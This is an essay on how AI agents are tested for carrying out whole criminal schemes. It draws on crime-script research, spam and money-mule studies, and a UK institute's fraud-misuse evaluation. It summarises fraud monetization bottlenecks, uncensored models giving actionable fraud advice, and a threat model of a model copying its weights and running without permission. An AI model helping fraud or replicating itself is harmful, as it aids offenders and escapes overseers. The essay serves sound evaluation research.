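# Testing whether AI agents can carry out whole harmful schemes, not only single steps

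## Crime scripts and how AI agents are scored

AI developers, government institutes and academic groups run dangerous-capability tests to find out whether an AI model could do serious harm, either by itself or when used by a criminal. Many of these tests concern agents, which are AI models that use tools to take actions over many steps, such as searching the web, running programs and sending messages. Testers often score one skill at a time, such as writing a believable message or breaking into a practice server. But a criminal has to complete the preparation, the act and the getaway, and may gain nothing by managing only two of them. Here, a scheme means the whole undertaking, from preparation to the offender's exit with the gain, and a sub-task means a single skill or step tested on its own. It is hard to judge how much anyone can learn about a scheme from scores on its sub-tasks.

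Phishing against bank customers is a plain example. Leclerc and Morgenthaler (2023), in *Examining emerging fraud facilitated by the internet through crime scripts*, reviewed 19 studies of online fraud, and one account they summarize has ten steps when the gang uses money mules (people whose accounts receive and pass on stolen funds). The group forms, gets hold of its fake websites and messages, recruits the mules, contacts victims, collects their personal details, obtains the codes that authorize a payment, and moves the money to a mule's account. It still has to withdraw the cash, resell any goods it bought and spend the proceeds. Now suppose the bank freezes the mule's account an hour after the transfer. All the deception has worked, the gang has done seven steps out of ten, and it has earned nothing. A tester who gave one mark per step would write down 70%. (The victim may still suffer,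 at least until the bank returns the money, so profit and harm can come apart.)

The part that failed is monetization, which means turning access, data or a victim's trust into money the offender can spend. In a study of serious fraud in Britain, the Police Foundation (2023) found that many offenses succeeded because the offenders could reach the proceeds without giving themselves away, and that in nine cases they had recruited money mules to do it. A stage is the bottleneck when its difficulty or cost limits how often the whole scheme succeeds. A test that leaves out that stage can give a high score to an agent that would never make any money.

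### Writing a crime out as a script

Criminologists have a method for analysing whole criminal schemes, which is to write them out as scripts. Derek Cornish proposed it in 1994 in *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention*. He worked in situational crime prevention, which tries to make particular crimes harder, riskier or less rewarding by changing the setting rather than the offender's character. That takes detailed knowledge of how people commit each crime. Cornish complained that for many crimes the available information covered only some parts of the process, so people designing preventive measures had concentrated on a few familiar points, such as the choice of target.

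The idea of a script came from cognitive psychology, where Roger Schank and Robert Abelson argued in the 1970s that people store routine knowledge as sequences of events. Their favorite example was a restaurant visit, in which a customer enters, waits for a seat, gets the menu, orders, eats, gets the check, pays and leaves. Earlier events make later ones possible. The sequence also needs a cast, props and a location, and it has variants, since a meal at a fast-food counter goes differently from one in an expensive dining room. Cornish applied all of this to crime, defining a crime script as a stage-by-stage account of the actions, people and resources that a type of crime requires. He wanted each script to cover a specific type, such as mugging on the subway, rather than robbery in general.

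To help analysts fill in a script he offered a "universal" one, a fixed list of scenes. Dehghanniri, in *Goal-driven Elaboration of Crime Scripts*, a doctoral thesis at University College London, lays out the joyriding version in nine:

| Scene | What the joyrider does |
|---|---|
| Preparation | Gathers tools |
| Entry | Enters a parking lot |
| Precondition | Loiters without attracting notice |
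| Instrumental precondition | Picks out a car |
| Instrumental initiation | Walks up to it |
| Instrumental actualization | Breaks in |
| Doing | Takes the car |
| Postcondition | Backs out of the bay |
| Exit | Leaves the lot |

The labels are clumsy, but having to fill in every heading on the fixed list helps an analyst notice what offenders leave out of their accounts. Cornish expected most of these gaps to be in the preparations and the aftermath.

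Later researchers often divide crimes into fewer stages. *Card-not-present fraud* (Bodker, Connolly and colleagues, 2022), a study of online purchases with other people's card details, uses preparation, "doing it" and "getting away". A general cybercrime script in the review by Leclerc and Morgenthaler has preparation, execution and monetisation. Both roughly match preparation, execution and exit, if exit means leaving with the gain.

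That proviso is easy to overlook. In the joyriding script, exit means driving out of a parking lot. Cornish illustrated robbery with a subway mugging and, for brevity, left out the later scenes in which the mugger disposes of the jewelry and credit cards. Dehghanniri reproduces another researcher's script for an invoice fraud inside a company, in which an employee gets access to a colleague's computer, creates a false customer, authorizes fictitious invoices, closes the application and logs off. The script ends there, with no step for collecting the money. By contrast, Cornish divides the professional resale of stolen cars into theft, concealment, disguise, marketing and disposal. The thieves get the car in the first scene but the money only near the end.

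### Where scripts come from, and how far to trust them

Researchers build scripts from whatever records they can get. Among the studies that Leclerc and Morgenthaler cover, one on phishing used phone taps and interviews with the investigation team, and one on ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) used Dutch court documents and interviews with experts. Others drew on 13 online markets for stolen data, or on victims' posts about their own cases. In *ScriptMind*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a system to warn people during scam calls, using an unusually large collection of 571 phone-scam cases that the Korean police had made public. They tested statistically whether one kind of statement followed another more often than chance would predict, which helps to separate the script from improvisation. However, the five-stage version they played to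 volunteers runs from the announcement of a fake criminal case to a notice of summons, and stops before any money moves.

Reviews of the method have been critical. Dehghanniri found 100 original scripts in 61 publications from 1994 to 2016. Only 49 of the publications gave information about their data, most of the scripts were written by intuition, without a recognized procedure, and few researchers had checked the quality of their scripts. (The published version of the review, Dehghanniri and Borrion (2021), in *Crime scripting*, extends the period to 2018.) Dehghanniri's thesis also reports an experiment in which 21 Dutch undergraduates, after a short training, watched the same silent 33-second video of a shop robbery and each wrote a script of it. All the scripts included something on the main stages, but their completeness varied widely. Professional analysts might agree more than these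 students, who were new to the method, but a video is also far easier material than a court file. In a further experiment, telling people what their script was for changed what they put in it.

Analysts also disagree on how many stages there are. In *Introducing object-oriented modelling to cybercrime scripting*, Madarie, Weulen Kranenbarg and de Poot (2024) found that few cybercrime scripts keep to nine categories and that some use only three. They repeat a colleague's view that confidence in a script rests "almost entirely" on its author's credibility. In *Rewriting the Script*, Ekblom and Gill (2015) consider the psychology that crime scripts borrow unclear and too narrow for the ways criminologists now use it. Many of the fraud studies in the review by Leclerc and Morgenthaler cover only a few stages.

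Another weakness of court files and phone taps is that they describe people the police found. Dehghanniri mentions a study of drug laboratories, based on court data, whose researchers conceded that their sample was small and perhaps unrepresentative. This may not matter much for preparation and execution, but it probably does for the exit, because a gang that investigators traced through its mule accounts is a poor guide to how untraced gangs cashed out.

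A crime script also records what people did, so it reflects human strengths and weaknesses. Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, asks whether theories of crime made for humans will be enough to explain what autonomous agents do, and the same doubt applies to scripts. A stage that takes a human gang weeks may take an agent minutes, or the reverse. A script is therefore weak evidence of how hard each stage will be for an AI model. It is much more useful as a checklist of stages to test, because even a rough script will show when a test ends before the payout.

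### What a test of an agent consists of

Testing an agent requires a task, an environment, a scorer and a number of attempts. The task is the instruction plus anything else the agent is given at the start. The environment is the real or simulated tools and surroundings the agent works with. In the basic setup, a simple program passes the result of each tool call back to the model until the model stops. The scorer is the rule for what counts as success. In a capture-the-flag task, a self-contained hacking puzzle, the agent has to find a hidden string, so the scorer only needs to compare the agent's answer with that string. In a cyber range, a simulated computer network where an attack must pass through many linked steps, the scorer can record how far the agent got. Some studies instead test people and measure uplift, which is how much better a person does with AI help than without it.

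The number of attempts allowed can change an agent's reported score. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time scores 20% on average, but if it gets five independent attempts and the task counts as solved when any of them works, the figure is 67%. The second figure is more relevant to crimes like scams, where someone who fails can write to another target. The first is more relevant to crimes like burglary, where setting off the alarm may rule out another attempt.

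*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark, shows how these choices work in practice. It has 110 harmful tasks in 11 categories, including fraud and cybercrime. Varying how much detail and help the agent receives brings the total to 440. The benchmark dates from the period of GPT-4o and was designed mainly to study whether models refuse, so it is now of interest for its scoring. Each task requires two to eight different tools, usually in a set order, with the result of one feeding into the next. The tools are imitations that affect nothing outside the test. For a function that sends money, for example, the scorer checks only whether the agent called it with the right card number. Most of the tools return an error message when the agent makes a mistake, so that it can correct itself and continue.

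The researchers wrote a short list of conditions by hand for scoring each task. In one published example, ordering a false passport, the four conditions are that the agent used all the expected tools, used them in the right order, wrote to the right address, and wrote a message that fitted its purpose. A second language model judges only the last condition. An agent that meets some of the conditions gets partial credit for the steps it completed, even though it did not finish the task. No passport is forged, and the test does not measure whether one would have arrived. Andriushchenko and colleagues write that the imitation tools make the tasks easier and less realistic, and that the tasks "do not themselves constitute end-to-end capabilities of concern".

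Partial credit separates a model that almost completed a task from one that never got started, but it can hide how many tasks a model finished. Suppose there are ten tasks with four conditions each. An agent that meets every condition on five tasks and none on the rest scores 50%, and so does an agent that meets two conditions on all ten, even though the second agent has finished no tasks. Reporting both the partial-credit score and the number of finished tasks solves this problem. *ReplicatorBench* (2026), a harmless benchmark in which agents try to repeat published findings in the social and behavioral sciences, takes roughly this approach. Each of its 39 tasks has a yes-or-no outcome, and the benchmark also gives partial credit through 3,128 checkpoints spread over three stages.

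Some testers assess component skills separately instead of setting the whole task. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, did this in RepliBench (2025), where the feared outcome is a model that copies itself onto other computers and keeps running without permission. The component skills included obtaining resources, getting hold of the model's own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), installing a copy on new hardware and keeping it running. Small tasks like these are cheaper and safer to run, testers can use many more of them, and the results show which skill is lagging. The opposite design requires end-to-end completion, meaning success at every required stage in one continuous attempt, with the start and end points stated.

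### Ruling out and ruling in

Component tests are much better at showing that an agent cannot complete a scheme than at showing that it can. If the scheme requires a step the agent cannot do, the agent will fail, however well it does the other steps. More generally, its success rate on the whole scheme cannot exceed its success rate on the weakest necessary step.

The inference holds only for an agent that works alone and by that particular route, and criminals seldom work alone. Cornish noted that in complex crimes different people often perform different scenes, and the ransomware groups in Leclerc and Morgenthaler's review have around 15 members and contract out parts of the job. An agent that can do only some stages of a scheme may still be useful to such a group. How useful depends on costs, which a pass-or-fail result does not measure. Failing a test also does not prove that the agent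 cannot do a stage. Ten failures in ten independent attempts are still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true success rate as high as 26%, and the agent may have failed because its tools were clumsy.

Passing every component test is weak evidence that an agent can carry out the whole scheme. When a late stage is tested separately, someone has already prepared its starting point. For example, the stolen password is in the file, or the victim already believes the story. In the full scheme, the agent has to produce that starting point itself, remember it, notice any problems with it, and decide when to move on. This work isn't part of any single component, so a tester can score every component without observing it.

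If a scheme has n necessary steps and an agent has an independent probability p of succeeding at each, it completes the whole scheme with probability pⁿ. For a 32-step scheme, that is about 19% when p is 0.95 and about 3% when p is 0.90.

| Success per step | 3 steps | 9 steps | 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 73% | 39% | 3% |
| 0.95 | 86% | 63% | 19% |
| 0.99 | 97% | 91% | 72% |

To have an even chance of completing a 32-step scheme, an agent needs an almost 98% chance of success on each step. The number of steps matters as much as the success rate on each one. Analysts disagree about whether a crime has three stages or nine, and a 95% success rate per step means something quite different in the two cases, so a per-step score is hard to interpret without knowing how big the steps are.

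The 19% figure rests on the untested assumption that steps succeed or fail independently, and real chains can succeed more or less often than that. The exact calculation multiplies the chance that the first step succeeds by the chance of each later step given that all the earlier ones succeeded. Testing steps separately does not measure those conditional chances. Suppose that testers watched whole attempts, recorded every step each time, and found that each of the 32 steps went right 95% of the time. The agent would complete the scheme 95% of the time if all the failures fell in the same 5% of attempts, but never if they were spread so that every attempt contained at least one. The second case is possible because 32 steps that each fail 5% of the time produce an average of 1.6 failures per attempt.

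If the agent can retry each failed step once, without penalty and with the same chance of success, its success rate per step rises from 0.90 to 0.99. Its chance of completing the 32-step chain then rises from 3% to 72%, a larger gain than most improvements in a model's raw skill would bring. This is one reason to look closely at environments that return helpful error messages.

Alternative routes also make a scheme more likely to succeed. Cornish insisted that scripts are not rigid chains in which each scene depends on the one before. In his stolen-car example, two ways of playing each of the five scenes give 32 possible routes to the same end, though he adds that not every combination works. Suppose each method works 70% of the time. With one method per scene, the thieves succeed in 17% of attempts. With two independent methods per scene, and freedom to switch when one fails, they succeed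 in 62%. An agent's failure at one step therefore blocks only the routes that include that step, so a tester who wants to rule out the scheme has to consider the other routes too.

Errors that carry over have the opposite effect. An agent may copy an account number wrongly at an early step, complete the next twenty steps without trouble, and notice a problem only when no money arrives. A scorer that judged those twenty steps one by one would pass them all. Repeating the failed withdrawal doesn't help, because the agent made the mistake much earlier and has to work out where.

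Retrying a failed step is also riskier in a real crime than in a simulation. Cornish points out that a restaurant is arranged to help the customer through the script, whereas an offender works in a hostile setting where some of the people involved are unwilling or unaware. A caller who gets the name of the victim's bank wrong, for example, loses the victim and may alert the bank.

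## Spam, stolen passwords and the payment stage

Before AI agents existed, researchers had measured two online crimes, spam and password theft, in unusual detail. In both, criminals could carry out the early stages on an enormous scale and still earn far less than that scale would suggest.

### Twenty-eight checkouts from 350 million emails

In *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues measured how often a spam email leads to a sale. Outsiders had been guessing, because spammers don't publish their accounts. The researchers infiltrated Storm, a botnet (a network of infected computers controlled remotely by criminals) that was already sending the spam. They ran some of the machines that relayed orders to the computers sending the emails, and changed the links in the emails so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the spammers' site.

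One campaign advertised an online pharmacy. Two others spread Storm itself by offering people a program they supposedly needed to view an electronic postcard. The table compares the pharmacy campaign with the larger of the two postcard campaigns.

| Stage | Pharmacy | Postcard |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses targeted | 347,590,389 | 83,655,479 |
| Emails that mail servers accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 21,100,000 |
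| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 3,827 |
| Clicks on "Checkout", or runs of the program | 28 | 316 |

The pharmacy campaign got one attempted purchase for every 12.4 million addresses. The two campaigns drew visitors at similar rates, but about one visit in 12 to the postcard site ended with someone running the free program, while only one in 376 to the pharmacy ended with an attempted purchase. Counting only visits would have missed nearly all of the difference in the campaigns' results.

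The 28 purchases would have brought in $2,731.88 over 26 days. Kanich and colleagues estimated that they had seen about 1.5% of the botnet, so the whole campaign may have taken in around $7,000 a day, or $3.5 million a year if it never paused. At the market rate of just under $80 per million emails, sending the 350 million emails would have cost more than $25,000, about ten times the revenue from the 28 purchases. A spammer who hired someone else's botnet would therefore have lost money, which led the researchers to suspect that Storm's owners were running the pharmacy campaign themselves. They also warned against applying their rates to other campaigns, and 28 purchases is a small sample to extrapolate from.

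The 28 were only attempted purchases. Clicking "Checkout" produced an error message because the researchers did not want to collect anyone's card details. Nobody knows how many of those people would have finished the purchase or had a card that worked.

### Following the spam to a bank

Many of the same researchers later studied what happens after the checkout. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) collected nearly a billion web links from three months of spam, visited the sites, and worked out which businesses were behind them. They focused on drugs, replica luxury goods and counterfeit software, and found 45 "affiliate programs" selling them. The spammer only advertises, typically for a 30–50% commission, while the program runs the store, takes the payment and has a supplier ship the goods.

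To find out which banks received the money, the researchers attempted 120 purchases with prepaid Visa cards. Of these, 76 were authorized, 56 settled (meaning that the money actually moved) and 49 produced a delivery. Ordinary customers probably did better, because almost half of the failed orders were with one program, which the researchers suspect they had alarmed by ordering so much. The 76 authorized payments led to 13 banks, and three banks served the programs behind more than 95% of the spam. Those three banks' share of sales could be different, because programs that send more spam don't necessarily sell more.

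The registration of web addresses was also concentrated, with a single Russian registrar accounting for almost 40% of the spam-advertised domains. But a spammer who loses a web address can buy another for under a dollar. Replacing a merchant account, which a shop needs to accept cards, took days or weeks, and few banks wanted this kind of customer. Levchenko and colleagues kept placing orders for another four months, during which many programs changed banks but only one new bank joined the list.

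This is why the drop-off at each stage is a poor guide to the bottleneck. In *Spamalytics*, by far the biggest drop came between the mail server and the visit to the site, but a botnet's owner could make up for that by sending more email, which would not help if there were no bank to process payments.

### When the banks closed the accounts

Levchenko and colleagues had predicted that losing a bank would hurt, but had not tested this. A year later, brand owners were making test purchases and complaining to the card networks, which pressed the banks to act. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 affiliate programs through this period. They placed 429 successful orders over two years and obtained the dates of roughly 170 complaints. Whenever a program stopped using a merchant account, they checked where its next payment went.

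| Next purchase from the program | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| Never succeeded | 18% | 21% |

So complaints mostly forced sellers to find another bank, and hardly changed the proportion whose payments stopped altogether. Switching banks was expensive, though, because banks commonly hold back 10% of a risky merchant's revenue for three to six months, and a seller whose account closes may forfeit that money, which could exceed $1 million.

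The counterfeit software business fared much worse. One large manufacturer targeted every program and then each new account the programs opened. Six of the 16 software accounts that drew complaints had no successful purchases afterward, and a user of a Russian-language forum wrote that "All OEM affiliate programs have closed" (OEM is the trade's name for this software). Most pharmacies kept operating, but with more difficulty. After one program began requiring photo identification from new customers, an advertiser reported that only about a tenth of his orders were going through.

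Brand owners chose which accounts to complain about, and a Latvian bank that handled payments for software sellers collapsed at about the time the manufacturer's campaign began, so this was not a controlled experiment. Still, all but a handful of the accounts that drew complaints disappeared within 30 days, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Park (2016) reports in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals* that action against a payment system also limited services that knock websites offline for a fee.

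### Why stolen passwords are cheap

Spammers have customers who want to pay them, but a thief with a stolen bank password has to take money that the owner and the bank will both want back. Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley argued that this is the hard part, first in *Phishing and Money Mules* (2010) and then more fully in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (2011).

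Florêncio and Herley start from Regulation E, a US rule that limits a consumer's loss from unauthorized electronic transfers to $50 if the consumer reports it promptly. Most banks refund the full loss. If anyone with a password could send money out of an account irreversibly and without a trace, a dishonest customer could move her savings to a second account of her own, report a theft and collect the refund. Banks could not afford to offer refunds if this were possible. Because they do offer them, Florêncio and Herley infer that banks have made such transfers very hard, and that a password alone only allows transfers the bank can undo.

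Thieves therefore use a money mule, who accepts a transfer that the bank can reverse and passes on one that it can't. In their example, a thief moves $9,000 from a victim to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission and forwards $8,100. When the fraud is discovered, the bank refunds the victim and takes the $9,000 back from the mule. The victim has lost nothing, and the thief has gained $8,100 at the mule's expense. If the mule can't repay, a bank takes the loss. According to the journalist Brian Krebs, who had interviewed more than 150 mules, most get a single transfer, so a thief needs a steady supply of them.

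Stolen passwords were plentiful. Researchers watching one botnet saw it collect 8,310 banking passwords in ten days, a rate of about 300,000 a year. Using a year's worth would have taken about as many money mules. The network company Cisco thought there might be as many as 10,000 stolen credentials for each one that the available mules could handle.

Phishers' choice of targets supports this. In 2007 the investment firm Fidelity managed around $1.3 trillion, while PayPal handled $12 billion in transactions. Yet 40% of phishing sites targeted PayPal, and the four largest US financial firms together drew less than 1% of attacks. Florêncio and Herley attribute this to the difficulty of getting money out of Fidelity, whose customers seldom send payments to strangers. In five thefts from small organizations that the two researchers take from Krebs's reporting, thieves moved about $5 million in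 total, and banks blocked or reversed about $4 million of it. The thieves still got away with about $1 million, so getting money out was hard but not impossible.

Their evidence from prices is weaker. Sellers on criminal forums asked for 5% or less of the balance in a stolen account, which suggests that emptying the account is most of the work. But Florêncio and Herley point out that no published study had observed a completed sale. In earlier work they had attributed the low prices to criminals cheating each other, which would push prices down even if mules were plentiful. They also name fraud detection by banks as another possible bottleneck. In their own version of the paper they wrote "We demonstrate that it is the mule accounts" which thieves plunder, but the magazine version (2012) has the softer "This suggests". They make a strong case that passwords were not the bottleneck, but only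 a plausible one that mules were.

### When the victim sends the money

Florêncio and Herley limited their claims to the bank accounts of US consumers. Their argument also holds only if the account's owner did not make the transfer and the bank can undo it. Several crimes that have since grown do not meet these conditions.

In a ransomware attack, the victim makes the payment, usually in cryptocurrency, and no bank can reverse it. This was hard to foresee in 2012, when McCoy and colleagues saw a few software sellers lose their card processing and try Bitcoin without success. They thought the success of such alternatives would depend on how familiar customers were with them and how badly customers wanted to pay. A company locked out of its own files may have no other way to get them back, while someone looking for cheap software can go to another site.

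Ransomware gangs therefore have much less need for mules to keep a payment from being reversed. But the victim may refuse to pay, and an irreversible payment may still be traceable. Bitcoin transactions are recorded on a public ledger, and in 2021 the US Department of Justice seized most of the bitcoin that the fuel company Colonial Pipeline had paid to a ransomware gang.

Instant bank transfers are a smaller change. They leave banks less time to stop a payment, and in many scams the victim makes the transfer, so a refund rule for unauthorized payments generally doesn't help. The money still has to arrive in somebody's account, so mules still appear in recent cases, such as those in the Police Foundation's study. However, since October 2024 British banks have generally had to reimburse individuals tricked into making a transfer. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, which gives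 the receiving bank a financial reason to look for mules among its customers.

The older studies cannot settle how much easier all this has made it to cash out. But they show that the bottleneck depends on payment systems and refund rules, and that it can move when those change, even if criminals become no more skilled.

### Reading a score that stops early

Suppose a gang steals 1,000 banking passwords a month but has only enough mules to make 20 transfers. Its income would double if an AI agent doubled the number of mules, but would not change if the agent doubled the number of passwords. Florêncio and Herley likewise wrote that a small fall in the number of compromised accounts would not reduce fraud at all. In spam, however, the success rates of the stages multiply, so if twice as many recipients visit the site and the same fraction of them buy, sales double, as long as a bank will take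 the payments.

The same improvement on a sub-task can therefore matter a great deal in one scheme and not at all in another. In account theft, working passwords were already abundant, so a test that ends when the agent obtains one covers a stage that was not holding offenders back. An equally good result would be more worrying for ransomware, because access brings an offender closer to a payment. Tests that end when a victim is convinced stop before the payment, as *Spamalytics* did at the checkout button. Some newer tests score agents in money, which at least draws attention to the later stages.

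AI could still help with the payment stage, even though that stage involves banks and accomplices. Many mules in the accounts that Florêncio and Herley cite believed they had taken a real job, so recruiting them required persuasion. An agent that is good at deceiving people might help recruit mules as well as find victims, and a test that scores only the conversation with the victim would miss recruiting mules, which is the more valuable use.

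## The UK institute's fraud tests across six stages

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) studied three types of fraud, following each from the offender's first plans to repeating it on a larger scale, not just the conversation with the victim. But the study assessed only the AI's advice, which nobody acted on, and the stages do not include moving the money.

The institute's work on crime began recently. A UK government press release of February 14, 2025, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, describes an early method. Staff collected questions asking for technical help with crimes, reworded them to make a larger set, and put them to various models. A language model then graded each answer as a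 refusal, unsubstantial or substantial. The institute acknowledged that these tests used only text, asked one question at a time, and measured only whether a model complied. They did not measure whether the answers, however long, would help a criminal.

### Twelve prompts for each fraud

The fraud study, which the institute announced in February 2026, used sequences of questions and graded how useful the answers were. *A multi-turn framework for evaluating AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime scenarios*, by Mai, Gausen and colleagues, covers three scenarios. In a romance scam, the offender pretends to love the victim and then asks for money. In CEO fraud, the offender impersonates the chief executive and tells an employee to make a payment. In identity theft, the offender uses someone else's personal details, for example to borrow in that person's name.

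The UK institute divided a fraud into six stages and matched each to techniques from an existing list of ways attackers use language models.

| Stage | Kind of AI help matched to it |
|---|---|
| Planning | Advice on strategy |
| Intelligence gathering and reconnaissance | Research on targets, their systems and weaknesses |
| Falsification | Deceiving people |
| Engagement and execution | Deceiving people, and acting after a break-in |
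| Evasion | Avoiding detection |
| Scaling | Writing software and scripts |

The six stages form a crime script, though the researchers don't call it that. They organized the stages around what a language model might contribute, whereas Cornish's universal script follows what the offender does. For each stage they wrote two prompts in advance and gave them to the model in order, so a run through one fraud took twelve prompts. The three offender profiles were a person without technical skills, a person with them, and an organized group.

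Experts from law enforcement and government reviewed the work at six points. They checked the stages against their own experience, said whether the scenarios were priority threats, and suggested constraints for each offender profile. They then examined whether the prompts followed the course of real attacks and whether a real offender might make the follow-up requests. Finally, they supplied examples for the scoring scales and scored some answers themselves. Most of the crime scripts in Dehghanniri's review received considerably less checking. But these checks still relied on expert judgment about what offenders do, and they could cover only the stages that the researchers had included or the experts thought to add.

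The fourteen models were mostly from 2025. They included five versions of Anthropic's Claude (the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5), two versions of OpenAI's o4-mini, xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and three models from the French company Mistral. The other two were small open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Third parties had modified these two to remove their safety training, and such models are often called "uncensored". All inputs and outputs were text.

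The researchers ran 20,088 evaluations. Three scenarios, three profiles, six stages and two prompts make 108 combinations, and 20,088 is exactly 186 times 108, so the total is large because they tested many models under many settings on much the same material.

### Two scales for a useful answer

Each answer received two scores on six-level scales. Actionability is how far an offender could use the answer directly in a fraud. Information access is how much better the model gathered or combined relevant information than a basic web search would. An answer can score higher on one scale than the other. For example, a polished letter may be ready to send but contain nothing hard to find. A good explanation of how a company approves payments could save an offender days of research, though the offender would still have to do all the work of carrying out the fraud.

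A refusal scored one on both scales, and a level-two answer gave roughly what someone could get from a basic internet search. Answers that scored near the top looked ready to use or showed specialized insight.

A language model scored the answers. Mai and colleagues compared its scores with those of human raters and found a strong correlation for actionability but weaker agreement for information access. The weaker agreement is understandable, because how hard something is to find depends on who is looking, but it means the information-access results deserve less confidence than the others. The researchers also warn that some high scores may be errors. In one romance-scam example, an uncensored model added a reminder to be honest and not to invent a persona, the opposite of what the offender wanted, and the answer still scored four for actionability. That score may be fair, since an offender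 can ignore the reminder and use the rest, but it shows how much the result depends on what the scorer counts as actionable.

### Mostly low scores

| Score | Actionability | Information access |
|---|---|---|
| Two or below | 88.5% | 67.5% |
| Three | 5.9% | 25.0% |
| Four or above | 5.6% | 7.5% |

The middle row is what remains after subtracting the other two. UK AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, a summary for general readers, concludes that text-based models "currently provide limited practical assistance for fraud". The actionability scores support this conclusion well for the models tested. The information access scores are more mixed, because almost a third of the answers scored above the level of a basic search, though most of those scored only three.

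The researchers' 94% interval for the actionability figure runs from 88.3% to 88.7%. This narrow range applies only to how these models answer these prompts. Running the same prompts thousands of times does not reduce the uncertainty about other frauds, because three scenarios are a small sample of the frauds people could attempt.

The choice of model affected actionability the most. In Mai and colleagues' regression, which separated the influences on this score, the gap between the most and least helpful models was 4.82, compared with 1.92 between types of fraud and 0.35 between offender profiles. Models gave the most help with CEO fraud and the least with identity theft. They also gave more help when requests were worded innocuously than when they were openly criminal. For innocuously worded requests, the predicted average actionability score ranged from 1.45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 3.26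 for an uncensored version of Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

For the uncensored models, 22.5% of answers scored four or above on actionability, about four times the overall rate. Mai and colleagues' statement that even the most helpful models rarely went above level two fairly describes the models as a group, but not the uncensored ones. The Llama average was 3.26 on a scale that stops at six, which requires nearly a third of the answers to be above two.

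The institute also states in its summary that the high-scoring answers came almost entirely from open-weight models with weakened or missing safeguards. The two uncensored models probably can't account for all of these answers. If all fourteen models were evaluated equally often, those two would contribute about 3.2 of the 5.6 percentage points. The rest would have to come from other models, perhaps open-weight ones whose original safeguards were weak.

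### Refusing and being unable

The eight-billion-parameter model is small by 2025 standards and probably knows less about fraud than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it scored higher because it answered. A low score in this study can mean that the model refused or that it tried to help and did so badly, and the percentages above combine the two. They measure what an offender would have got from these models as they were, with little effort. That is reasonable to measure, but it doesn't show what the strongest models could do for an offender if they cooperated fully.

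For this reason, one of the institute's conclusions goes too far. UK AISI writes that "Safety alignment, not capability level, determines misuse risk", having found no trend toward more help from larger or newer models. But the larger and newer models in the sample generally had safeguards, and the two uncensored ones were small. With no powerful uncensored model to compare, the study could not show how much capability matters once a model is willing to help. There is also some evidence in the study that it does matter. Among the six models that could reason at length before answering, longer reasoning went with more helpful answers on both scales. (The version of o4-mini with web search scored slightly lower than the ordinary one, but it may have had extra safeguards, so this reveals little about the value of searching.)

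This matters because strong open-weight models are not rare. In July 2026, the institute reported that two recent ones performed about as well on hacking tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to the publication list in UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*. That result covers hacking rather than fraud, and most open-weight models come with some safety training. Still, an offender in late 2026 can download a far more capable model than either of the uncensored ones in the study, so the 22.5% figure may be well out of date.

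Mai and colleagues interpret the small effect of the offender profile to mean that models respond more to what someone asks for than to how skilled the person is. This does not show that AI helps all offenders equally. The same paragraph of advice could give a novice their first sensible plan but contain nothing new for an organized group. Measuring uplift would require participants with different levels of skill, and this study had none.

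### Advice at every stage

The study covered much more of the scheme than a test of one persuasive message would, and the researchers kept the stages in order. However, it did not test whether an AI could complete the scheme from start to finish, and its results should not be described as if it had.

The prompts did not change with the model's answers. The researchers put the same later prompts to a model, including those on reconnaissance, whether its first-stage plan was useless or excellent. This could bias the results in either direction. A determined offender would have asked again after a poor answer, and might have got something better than the study recorded. But a model could also score well on a late stage without having produced anything an offender would need to reach that stage.

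No one acted on the answers, so a message that looked ready to send could score well even if a real person would not have believed it, and a plan could score well despite a flaw that would only show up in use. The tests involved no victims, and tests that target people are a separate line of research. The models also had no accounts, phones or websites to operate, though one could search the web. They acted only as advisers, so they were not tested on tasks such as detecting a bounced email or keeping track of which false name they had given someone a week earlier.

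The main results are also shares of answers, which are difficult to convert into shares of schemes. For example, 22.5% of answers from uncensored models scored four or above. A fraud could be counted as covered if at least one of the two answers at each stage scored that high. If the high scores were spread at random, the models would cover all six stages in about 0.4% of runs. If some runs had exactly one high-scoring answer at every stage and the others had none, the figure would be 45%. If no model ever gave a high-scoring answer on one stage, such as evasion, it would be zero.

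The regression has terms for the model, the type of fraud, the offender profile and the way of asking, but none for the stage. Its estimates therefore cannot show whether AI was more useful for planning than for evasion, or whether any stage was a bottleneck. This omission is unfortunate because UK AISI had aimed to break its risk models down into "load bearing activities", the parts of a crime where AI assistance would make a large difference. UK AISI's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?*, from July 2025, likewise describes looking for the critical stages at which AI could make a crime more likely to succeed.

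### After the victim pays

None of the six stages covers what happens to the money, such as receiving it in a bank account, passing it on through a money mule and withdrawing it. The engagement and execution stage deals with the victim, and evasion and scaling follow. Evasion comes closest, but the techniques that Mai and colleagues matched to it hide an attack from detection systems.

Accounts of real frauds give much more weight to moving the money than the six stages do. Leclerc and Morgenthaler found three elements common to the frauds they reviewed: communicating with the victim, recruiting accomplices, and using money mules. Only the first is clearly included in the six stages. In testimony to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Maimon divides large online romance fraud networks into an organizer, an extender who recruits more scammers, an executor, and "money movers". A group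 that fills the other three roles but has no one to move money has the same problem as the gangs with too many stolen passwords.

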